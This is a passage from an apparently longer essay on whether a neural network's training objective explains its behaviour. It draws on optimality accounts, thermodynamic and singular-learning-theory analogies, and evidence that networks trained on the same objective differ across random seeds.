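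But the engineers have a record of the actual reward, which psychologists lack for goalkeepers. If the difference was 1, the optimum was 45%, and a model that gives the second answer 40% of the time falls short of it.

The objective is also a known cause of the network's behaviour, because the loss or reward determines each change to the weights. The optimum does not affect these changes, since gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights. The optimum therefore helps to explain the behaviour only if training gets close to it.

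Researchers can also test their explanations by experiment. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that complicated systems like neural networks are "easy to find stories in". A neuroscientist can blame puzzling results on activity in a brain region that nobody recorded. Researchers studying an artificial network don't have this excuse, because they can observe and alter every unit and intervene during training.

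The analyst still has some freedom, because the objective and the data may not determine which solution training finds. Griffiths and colleagues note that one can interpret a network's learning algorithm as a prior over its weights. The simplest case is weight decay, in which engineers discourage large weights by adding a penalty such as w²/(2s²) for each weight w to the total log loss. Apart from a constant, the penalty is minus the logarithm of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Minimising the sum therefore finds the most probable weights given the data and that prior, and the analyst can read s from the training code. Gradient descent without a penalty also favours some solutions, but the analyst can't read which ones from the code and has to propose a prior.

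A common proposal is that training favours simple solutions, but how simple a solution is depends on the measure. For example, the length of the shortest program for a predictor varies with the programming language. If each extra bit halves a predictor's prior probability, switching to a language that adds ten bits to only one of two predictors' programs changes the odds between them by a factor of 1,024. Wurgaft and colleagues measured simplicity by the length of compressed Python code, then fitted the strength of the preference for simplicity to the networks' predictions.

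### Why the network does it and how

Some philosophers would not accept even an accurate prediction as an explanation. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) applies the mechanistic tradition in philosophy of science to neural networks. This tradition aims at "explaining why by explaining how". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want an explanation to match the network's intermediate activity at each layer as well as its outputs. An optimality account describes no intermediate steps, so it cannot meet this standard.

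An optimality account can explain why a network uses a particular mechanism, which a description of the mechanism does not. The coin network, for example, forecasts 6/34 after 5 ones in 32 flips. Suppose researchers found that some units count the ones, others count the flips, and a later layer adds 1 to the first count and 2 to the second before dividing. They would know how the network makes its forecast, but not why it adds 1 and 2 instead of, for example, 3 and 6. It adds 1 and 2 because the biases of the training coins were uniformly distributed. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point about people. If scientists had identified every process in the mind, they would still want to know why it uses those processes and not others.

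### Four tests of an objective-level claim

In the 2011 debate, *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* recommended holding Bayesian models to the same empirical standards as other models. For a claim about a neural network, four questions cover most of what the critics asked for.

*Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) criticises the habit of calling judgments optimal once the results are known. For networks, when a prediction was made matters less than whether it used the network's behaviour. Feder and Urbanke's calculations pass this test because they used only the source. McCoy and colleagues' argument passes it for the direction of GPT-4's errors but not for their size.

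An optimality account is more likely to fit a network by luck if the analyst had many free choices in building it. Fitted constants are easy to count, but the analyst may also have chosen the prior, the complexity measure and the candidate predictors. A freely chosen prior over 100 tasks contains 99 adjustable numbers. Analysts also choose which results to report. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that researchers select the tasks on which people look optimal and the models that make them look optimal. If an analyst tries 20 independent versions of an account, and each has a 5% chance of fitting by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fit.

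**Does it beat a rival account?** In reply to the study of life expectancy and other everyday predictions, Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that a crude rule based on two remembered cases fitted the answers as well as the Bayesian model did. A later study designed to separate the two favoured the Bayesian model. Separating two accounts requires looking for cases where they disagree, which was not done in the popcorn experiment.

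Griffiths and colleagues object to some of these comparisons. They argue that a physicist's theory of bird flight doesn't compete with a biologist's account of wing muscles, and that the correct mechanism should usually fit better because it also captures departures from the optimum. This is a good reason not to discard an optimality account just because a mechanistic one fits better, but the optimality account should still be compared with simpler predictors, such as one that only counts which symbol usually comes next.

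One test of an optimality account is to change the objective and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This is the hardest test to pass by adjusting assumptions, and psychologists can seldom use it. Lillicrap and Kording value the training recipe partly because it allows such changes. Retraining the coin network on only the coins with biases 0.1 and 0.5 should lower its forecast from about 0.176 to about 0.100. If the forecast stays at 0.176, the account is wrong or the training fell short. Changes that don't affect the optimum, such as replacing the zeros and ones with two letters throughout, should make almost no difference.

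A related test is to train a network for longer on the same objective. The optimality account failed this test for the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on many tasks.

Most researchers outside the companies that build large language models cannot retrain them, so they compare existing models, such as GPT-4 and o1. These may differ in data, size and design as well as in their training objectives, and any of these could explain a difference in behaviour.

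## When does the comparison with thermodynamics hold?

A physicist who knows the temperature and volume of Marr's bottle of gas can calculate its pressure. Someone who explains a network by its training objective hopes to predict the network's behavior in a similar way. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether trained networks share the features that make the gas predictable.

### Why a gas is predictable

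One mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, approximately obeys

pV = RT,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature in kelvins and R a constant, about 8.31. At 300 kelvins in a 25-litre container, the pressure is 8.31 × 300/0.025, or about 99,700 pascals, which is roughly atmospheric pressure.

This works because the gas is near equilibrium. Its pressure and temperature have stopped changing and no longer depend on how someone filled the container. It also works because almost all arrangements of the molecules with the same energy and volume look alike. If the container holds 100 molecules, the share in the left half typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points. If it holds 10²², the typical difference is about 0.0000000005 percentage points. Finally, a few variables are enough to describe the gas, since any two of pressure, volume and temperature determine the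 third.

For a network, equilibrium would mean training until its statistics settle and the starting weights stop mattering. For the comparison to hold, nearly all weight settings with the same training loss would also have to behave alike, and a few measurable quantities would have to predict the others, including the ones people care about.

### Why the lowest energy is not enough

Even in physics, finding the state with the lowest energy doesn't tell you which state a system will be in. Ice has less energy than liquid water, yet it melts in a warm room. At a fixed temperature and volume, a system settles into the state with the lowest free energy, which is

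F = U − TS.

U is the average energy and S is the entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that the state allows. Melting a mole of ice takes about 6,010 joules and raises its entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin. At −10 °C (263 kelvins), the entropy term is worth 263 × 22, or about 5,790 joules, which is less than the energy cost, so the ice stays frozen. At 10 °C it is worth about 6,230 joules, and the ice melts. (At fixed pressure, physicists use a close relative of F, but for ice the difference is tiny.)

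The formula comes from counting arrangements. At equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T), with T now in units of energy. Suppose state A is a single arrangement with energy 0, and state B consists of 100 arrangements with energy 1 each. The odds of B over A are 100 × exp(−1/T). At T = 0.1 they are about 0.005, so the system is almost always in A. At T = 0.5 they are about 13.5, so it is usually in B, although every arrangement in B has more energy than A.

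The optimum for reward training with a drift penalty has the same form, with the reward as negative energy and β as the temperature. This match with thermodynamics is exact, but it concerns how a model spreads probability over answers. Predicting which weights training will find is a separate and harder problem. An analyst who looks only for the lowest loss, as a physicist might look only for the lowest energy, ignores how much of the space of possible weights each solution occupies.

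### How much of weight space a solution occupies

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory supplies the missing term for a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a prior φ(w) over weights. After n examples, its posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average log loss on those examples. If we match the exponential factor to exp(−E/T), the loss corresponds to the energy and 1/n to the temperature, so more data lowers the temperature.

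The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ, where Zₙ is the average of exp(−nLₙ(w)) over the prior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) splits it into the expected total loss under the posterior and the divergence of the posterior from the prior. A solution therefore costs more if it requires the learner to narrow down the weights more. Watanabe's formula, which he gives in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), is the score that Carroll and colleagues applied to small transformers:

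Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n.

Here w₀ is the best setting of the weights and λ is the learning coefficient. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines λ by the fraction of weight space whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this fraction falls roughly as ε^λ. With n examples, a learner can hardly distinguish weights whose average losses differ by less than 1/n, so the fraction that counts as equally good is about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of that is λ log n. (The full formula has a further term in log log n and a remainder that doesn't grow with n.)

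For example, suppose a toy network with two weights outputs w₁w₂ and the correct output is always 0. Its squared error is (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of the settings have an error below 0.0001. If the error were w₁² + w₂² instead, there would be one best setting, and only about 0.008% of settings would have an error below 0.0001. The learning coefficient, λ, is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second. In ordinary statistical models with d weights and one best setting, λ is d/2. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that Watanabe's formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings, which makes λ smaller than d/2.

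Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50, and solution B has a loss of 0.12 and a λ of 10. After 1,000 examples, A's free energy is 100 + 50 × 6.91, or about 445, and B's is 120 + 10 × 6.91, or about 189, so the learner strongly favors B despite its higher loss. The free energies are equal when 0.02n = 40 log n, at about n = 19,800. After that, A has the lower free energy.

The odds switch abruptly, from over a million to one in favour of B at 19,000 examples to over a million to one in favour of A by 20,600. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes such jumps of the posterior from one region of weight space to another as phase transitions, and predicts that they will dominate learning in networks.

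The preferred solution isn't always the one that predicts best. Another of Watanabe's results is that limited data adds about λ/n to the expected loss on new examples. At n = 10,000, the expected loss is 0.105 for A and 0.121 for B. A has been the better predictor since about n = 2,000, but B still has the higher posterior probability because the posterior depends on all the examples, including the early ones on which A did badly.

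An analyst who knew only the losses would have predicted A throughout. To predict B, the analyst would also need λ for both solutions, which the objective alone doesn't provide because λ depends on how the architecture maps weights to outputs. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposes a version of λ that measures the complexity of one trained network, but measuring it requires the network's weights. The trade-off between loss and complexity used to predict when small transformers would start to memorize has the same form, with program length in place of λ.

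### Does the limit describe real networks?

Watanabe proved his formula for Bayesian learners, but engineers train neural networks with gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that the formula describes real networks, even if they learn in a Bayesian way. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts the theorem but points out that it keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity. Real networks have many weights, and in the worst case the approximation may require an amount of data exponential in the number of weights. He concedes that worst cases are often irrelevant in practice.

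He also objects that the theory needs exact degeneracy. In the toy network, adding a small term to the error, making it (w₁w₂)² + 0.001 × (w₁² + w₂²), replaces the cross of perfect settings with a single best point and raises λ from ½ to 1. But the new value describes the near-optimal weights only after about a million examples. Before then, the network is between the two cases, and neither value of λ is accurate. Real losses contain many such small terms, because a network usually only approximates the function it is learning.

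Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the formula fails. One is modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In an analysis using methods from statistical physics, which experiments confirmed, each neuron's weights behave like random draws from a fixed distribution. The free energy then depends mainly on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, and no single degenerate solution dominates it.

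The other case is approximating a large matrix of weights by the product of two narrower ones. The theory gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks they fall gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th value, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4 the thousandth value is 6% of the first, and no clear gap separates the large values from the small ones. Vaintrob reports that the formula then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but he leaves out most of the calculation.

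He still values the field's measurements. An estimate of λ can track how complicated a network's solution is, whether or not Watanabe's limit explains the estimate. He would prefer to call the estimate a heat capacity, which is a physicist's name for the same measured quantity and implies nothing about degenerate solutions.

### Is a network in training near equilibrium?

Gradient descent normally computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering even after the loss has levelled off. Several papers from 2025 treat this jitter as heat.

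*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose outputs stay the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Common normalization layers make this true of the weights that feed into them. Since the loss doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, each gradient step is at right angles to the vector and makes it slightly longer. For example, a step of length 1 lengthens a vector of length 10 to about 10.05. Weight decay shortens the vector, and its length settles where the two effects balance.

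This balance gives pV = RT exactly if the volume V is half the squared length of the weight vector, the pressure p is the strength of weight decay, and the temperature T reflects the learning rate and the noise in the gradients. For a network with d weights, R is (d − 1)/2. The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction.

The researchers tested this on a small image classifier with 43,692 weights, trained for a million steps at constant settings. The theory predicts that the length of the weight vector grows as the fourth root of the ratio of learning rate to weight decay, so a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate should double it. The measured lengths matched this prediction except at high settings. A relation between the entropy and the two settings also held to within about 3%, but this second result is weaker evidence than it looks because the entropy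 includes a term for the length. Given the length formula, the relation tests only whether the two settings affect the direction of the weights through their product alone.

The result is also of limited help in predicting behaviour from the objective. In a real network the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so the "energy" is an unknown function of both the loss and the noise. Sadrtdinov and colleagues could check the gas law without knowing this function, but not whether training minimises the free energy. The length of the weight vector in such a network also has no effect on its outputs.

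*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a more realistic case, comparing a language model's loss to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The weights bounce quickly between the sides while drifting slowly downstream. In a direction with curvature a, the bouncing has a variance of about hs²/(2a), where h is the learning rate and s measures the gradient noise. The average extra loss is ½a times this variance, or about hs²/4. The curvature cancels, so every steep direction adds the same extra loss. This matches equipartition in physics, where vibrating parts at a given temperature have the same average energy however stiff their springs are.

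The extra loss should therefore be proportional to the learning rate, which acts as the temperature. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights, and lowered the learning rate to a different final value in each run. For the larger final values, the loss was about 3.145 + 110 × the final learning rate, as predicted. But the loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose again at smaller values. The researchers' explanation is that the learning rate fell too quickly for the bouncing weights to adjust. Similarly, molten silica becomes a glass instead of a crystal if it cools too quickly, and the properties of the glass depend on how it was cooled.

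Liu and colleagues estimated from the slope of the line that GPT-2 small has about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the total. Only these come close to equilibrium. During the long middle part of training, the model improves by drifting slowly along the other directions, and this drift has not finished when the engineers stop training. Thermodynamics therefore describes the jitter in such a model better than it describes what the model learns.

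*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained networks are typical of the networks with the same training loss. The researchers treated the weights as atoms and used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The tasks ranged from separating 40 points on two spirals to predicting a property of polymers. At a given low training loss, the most common kind of network did at least as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, and often clearly better.

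This supports part of the comparison with a gas. Among weights that fit the training data, one kind of behaviour takes up most of the space, and it performs well on test data. But gradient descent didn't lead to it, so an analyst who assumed equilibrium would have predicted the wrong test performance. The gap between equilibrium and gradient descent was smaller in wider networks. It is hard to say how large it would be in a big model, because the researchers used little data, with only 250 training images in one task.

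### Entropic forces

A system can feel a force even when its energy is the same everywhere. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have more possible arrangements when they are coiled, a pull that physicists call an entropic force. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive a similar effect for gradient descent. Because it takes steps of finite size, based on random batches, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

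loss + (h/4) × average squared size of the batch gradient,

where h is again the learning rate and weight decay is left out. Among solutions with equal loss, training then drifts towards those where the gradients are small.

Suppose a toy network outputs w₁w₂x, and the right answer is x plus some noise. Every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 has the lowest possible loss. But the noise keeps the gradients from vanishing, and their squared size is proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and about 100 for the pair (10, 0.1), so training pushes the weights towards (1, 1), which we couldn't predict from the loss alone.

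The term "effective entropy," used by Ziyin and colleagues, can mislead because the quantity measures the size of gradients and doesn't count arrangements. Training reduces it, whereas in physics higher entropy makes a state more favorable at a fixed temperature. The theory still makes the surprising prediction that gradients should grow when engineers lower the learning rate partway through training, because this weakens the penalty on large gradients. In an image classifier, the gradients grew after the first drop in the learning rate. The second drop made little difference, which the researchers attribute to the learning rate already being small.

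Their proofs apply to networks with exact symmetries, such as the freedom to double w₁ and halve w₂, but they saw similar effects in networks without such symmetries. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the penalty on gradient size appears weaker than a related effect, the tendency of training to avoid regions where the loss is sharply curved.

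### What a network retains from its past

A network can hold traces of how it was trained, whereas a gas at a given pressure, volume and temperature holds no trace of how it reached that state. In the toy network with two weights, w₁² − w₂² would never change if the steps were infinitely small, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Training from (0.1, 0.1) would end at (1, 1), but training from (2, 0) would end near (2.06, 0.49). Finite steps and noise gradually remove the difference, and Ziyin and colleagues argue that different networks can arrive at similar solutions because this information about the starting point is lost. However, training may end before that happens.

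The order of the examples matters too. Suppose a model outputs a single adjustable number, and half the training targets are 0 and half are 1. An output of 0.5 gives the lowest squared error. If the targets arrive in random order and the steps are small, training ends near 0.5. If all the zeros come first and there are enough examples of each, it ends near 1, and in the opposite order it ends near 0. A language model is trained on text prediction, then on examples of good answers, then with rewards, so finding the optimum for all its training data pooled together would give the wrong answer. One can still explain each stage by its objective, taking the previous stage's model as the starting point, as the formula for reward training does with its reference model.

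### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that theorists can build a physics-like science of networks anyway. They call it learning mechanics. It would study how weights move during training and predict averages over many weights or examples. They point out that researchers know every rule of the training process and can record every weight, which nobody can do for the molecules in a gas. What makes networks hard to understand, in their view, is complexity rather than secrecy. (Outside the companies that train the largest models, it is often both.)

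For those who make the comparison, the best evidence that a few variables can be enough to describe a network is the scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights and the computation used. If it fell as the −0.1 power of the data, for example, ten times as much data would reduce it by about 21%. Sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights, also follows a regular pattern. When each step uses all the training data, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/h, where h is the learning rate, then stays there. In a valley with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ha, so the weights overshoot by more each time if a exceeds 2/h.

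Engineers can also tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one, provided they follow the theory's rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width.

Simon and colleagues compare this work to the derivation of the gas law, which assumes infinitely many molecules but is accurate for a real bottle. Many theorists likewise treat a real network as an approximation to an infinitely large one. But the infinite network's behavior depends on how the initial weights shrink as the width grows. The network's internal features stay almost fixed during training if the output weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, but they change if the weights shrink as one over the width. The amount of data has to grow as well, because engineers who want the best result for a given amount of computation increase data in proportion to the number of weights.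 This fits Vaintrob's objection to a limit that increases only the data.

The paper proposes a division of labour in which learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, the study of their internal mechanisms would be the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals would be the psychology. Learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to explain what a network's internal features mean. But it could help establish when assumptions used in the study of internal mechanisms hold, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. That study would in turn supply discoveries for learning mechanics to explain. Theorists have already modelled the formation of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the input.

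Simon and colleagues liken the three subjects to Marr's levels, with physics at the bottom. Objective-level explanations belong at the top, so learning mechanics is not one of them. It could make them more reliable, though, by predicting whether training will come close to the optimum. Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformers, for example, fell short of it.

### The missing variables

Neither the scaling laws nor the gas law for weights predicts how a network will answer a particular question. Separate training runs on the same objective can produce models that have the same average loss but give different answers to the same question. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most large-scale statistics of networks don't obey any simple law, or at least don't appear to until someone finds the right quantity to compare them with. Even for the loss, nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent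 of a scaling law in advance for realistic networks, so engineers have to fit it to smaller training runs.

*Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* suggests where better variables might come from. It considers two electronic components in a row, trained so that a low input voltage gives a low output voltage and a high input gives a high output. The voltages that pass between the components form an interface. If the interface allows a wide range of voltages, more settings of the first component will work, but fewer settings of the second will, since it has to handle the whole range. The post conjectures that training ends near the interface that allows the most settings overall. If this were true of neural networks, an analyst could predict something about a network's internal organisation by counting settings.

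The post presents no experiment, and a commenter doubts its premise. Training can nearly always use spare weights to lower the loss a little further, if only by memorizing more examples, so few weights may remain free to vary in a fully trained network. The commenter suggests counting the free weights separately for each input instead. For example, the weights that store the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary freely on any input that doesn't require it.

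## Why do networks trained on the same objective behave differently?

Two networks can have the same loss and still produce different outputs for a new input, even if each has only two weights and was trained on the same single example.

### One example, many solutions

Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its training set contains only the input (1, 2), with a target of 5. The weights (1, 2) give 1 + 4 = 5, so their loss is zero. The loss is also zero for (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and every other pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. On the new input (1, 0), the model outputs w₁, so these three solutions give outputs of 1, 5 and 0. The objective gives no reason to expect one output rather than another.

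Networks trained on the same objective can behave differently because the training method and the starting weights both affect which solution they reach. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, show that for a linear model with squared error, each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to its input. In this example, the second input is twice the first, so the second weight always moves twice as far. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (1, 2), while a method that changes both weights by equal amounts ends at (5/3, 5/3), and the model then outputs about 1.67 on the new input. If gradient descent starts from (3, 0) instead, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), and the model outputs 3.4.

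More data narrows down the solutions only if it is varied. A second example with input (2, 4) and target 10 rules out none of them, but one with input (1, 0) and target 1 rules out all except the solution (1, 2).

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference.

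For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, compared with less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

### Failures that the objective does predict

Some failures on new data have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so the best predictor for those images would use it. An analyst could have foreseen this failure from the objective and the data, and every well-trained copy of the network should share it. The hospital system that treats a doctor's order for a test as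 a sign of danger is another example.

If the training process is underspecified, copies of the network may fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues therefore retrain a network several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the copies score nearly the same on ordinary test data but very differently on unusual data, the objective can't be the reason for the difference.

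Agreement between copies is harder to interpret, because they also share an architecture and an optimiser. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location would have worked perfectly. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects.

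Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning it does well on ordinary tests but fails under different conditions. Their network connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the image, could not have taken this shortcut. A hundred copies of their network might all have used location, but the architecture would still be part of the reason.

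Some shortcuts have more than one cause. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. The objective explains why the network used the token, because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others and an optimal predictor would use that information. But an optimal predictor would also use any signs of pneumonia in the lungs, so the objective doesn't explain why this network learned little about them.

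### The same score from different seeds

In the best-known experiment with random seeds, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added classifier.

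On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. The researchers then used a test designed to detect models that assume a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Some of its questions swap the subject and object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these questions, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%.

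The copies shared some failures. Nearly all of them wrongly judged that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor", and none got more than 4% of such questions right. So the training recipe produced some failures reliably, while others varied by chance between copies, and the standard score revealed neither kind.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in any of many minima of the loss, all about equally attractive. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss.

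D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in many other systems. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them, where the mean accuracy was 19.7%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. A larger classifier trained on much more data was far more accurate on altered images, but its copies also varied much more on some of them than on ordinary photographs.

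Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs, so networks with equal accuracy can still give different answers for many images. The two copies disagreed on 51% of photographs that showed objects in varied positions and settings, compared with about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

A language model's behavior depends on its first training stage as well as its last. D'Amour and colleagues trained five BERT models from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then measured the correlation between each fine-tuned model's associations of gender with occupation and American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although scores on the similarity task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

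Some of the variation between seeds depends on which questions happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation over the whole distribution the questions came from was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent difference between copies would vanish on a large enough test. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its copies really did differ in quality. Training was unreliable, and some runs ended with a worse solution than others. The choice of test questions is not a plausible explanation for a range of 0% to 66%.

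Very small networks also show this clearly. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-neuron networks with four weights each. The neurons' activity started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at time 10. In some networks the activity then stayed near the target. In others it kept circling, or it passed through the target and died away. The loss depended only on the activity at time 10, so what happened afterward did not affect it.

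The researchers also trained 400 larger networks to reproduce an interval. Each network received two pulses, 20 to 50 time steps apart, and had to respond after an equal delay. The networks fell into a few types with different internal algorithms, and these types behaved differently from one another when the intervals were longer than those in training. One network, for example, responded before the second pulse arrived.

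### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law that generated its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had to predict each planet's next position from a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R-squared above 0.9999.

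To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that already computed something like force should learn this quickly. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

Under Newton's law, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. After training the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems, the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

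The objective explains why the network didn't need Newton's law. The simulation left out the gravity between planets, so every orbit was an ellipse. A network that fits an ellipse to the earlier positions and continues it can reach the same loss as one that calculates forces.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced boards that had the wrong pieces but allowed the correct legal moves. An analyst could have expected this too, because the loss at each point in the game depends only on the next move, so a network can make the same forecast for two boards that allow the same moves.

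Architecture can affect a network's behavior even when the objective and data are the same. Vafa and colleagues trained five architectures on sequences of steps left and right along a line of five positions, and all five always predicted a legal next step. The researchers then trained the networks further on a new task and measured whether each one treated sequences that ended at the same position alike. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78.

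*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

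With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity (R-squared 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In terms of Anderson's rational analysis, they had changed the network's limits but not its goal or environment.

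The networks that used more positions also predicted orbits more accurately. The objective therefore favours the ellipse when the architecture allows it. The researchers obtained the Newtonian network by imposing a restriction that made its predictions worse. Their task was easier than the original one in an important respect, because the sun always had the same mass and the force depended only on the planet's position. They looked for the force in the network's activity and didn't repeat the test that involves further training, so we don't know whether their Newtonian network would pass it.

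### Evidence from language models

Training a large language model a hundred times would be very expensive, so there is less comparable evidence for such models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) proposes measuring the difference between copies by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities. Earlier studies used correlations, which can miss large differences. If one simple model is much more confident than another but ranks the words in the same order, the correlation between them can be almost perfect.

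This measure also fits the theory of text prediction. The log loss has a single optimum on text from the training distribution, so two perfectly trained copies would have zero divergence on that text. If they do diverge, at least one of them has not reached the optimum. Reward training without a drift penalty can have many optima, so even perfectly trained copies could differ.

Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a small version of their test. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't describe the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. The models' training text almost certainly included Newton's law, so the test is better evidence of whether they could identify when to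 use it than of whether they had learned it.

### Adding inductive bias to the account

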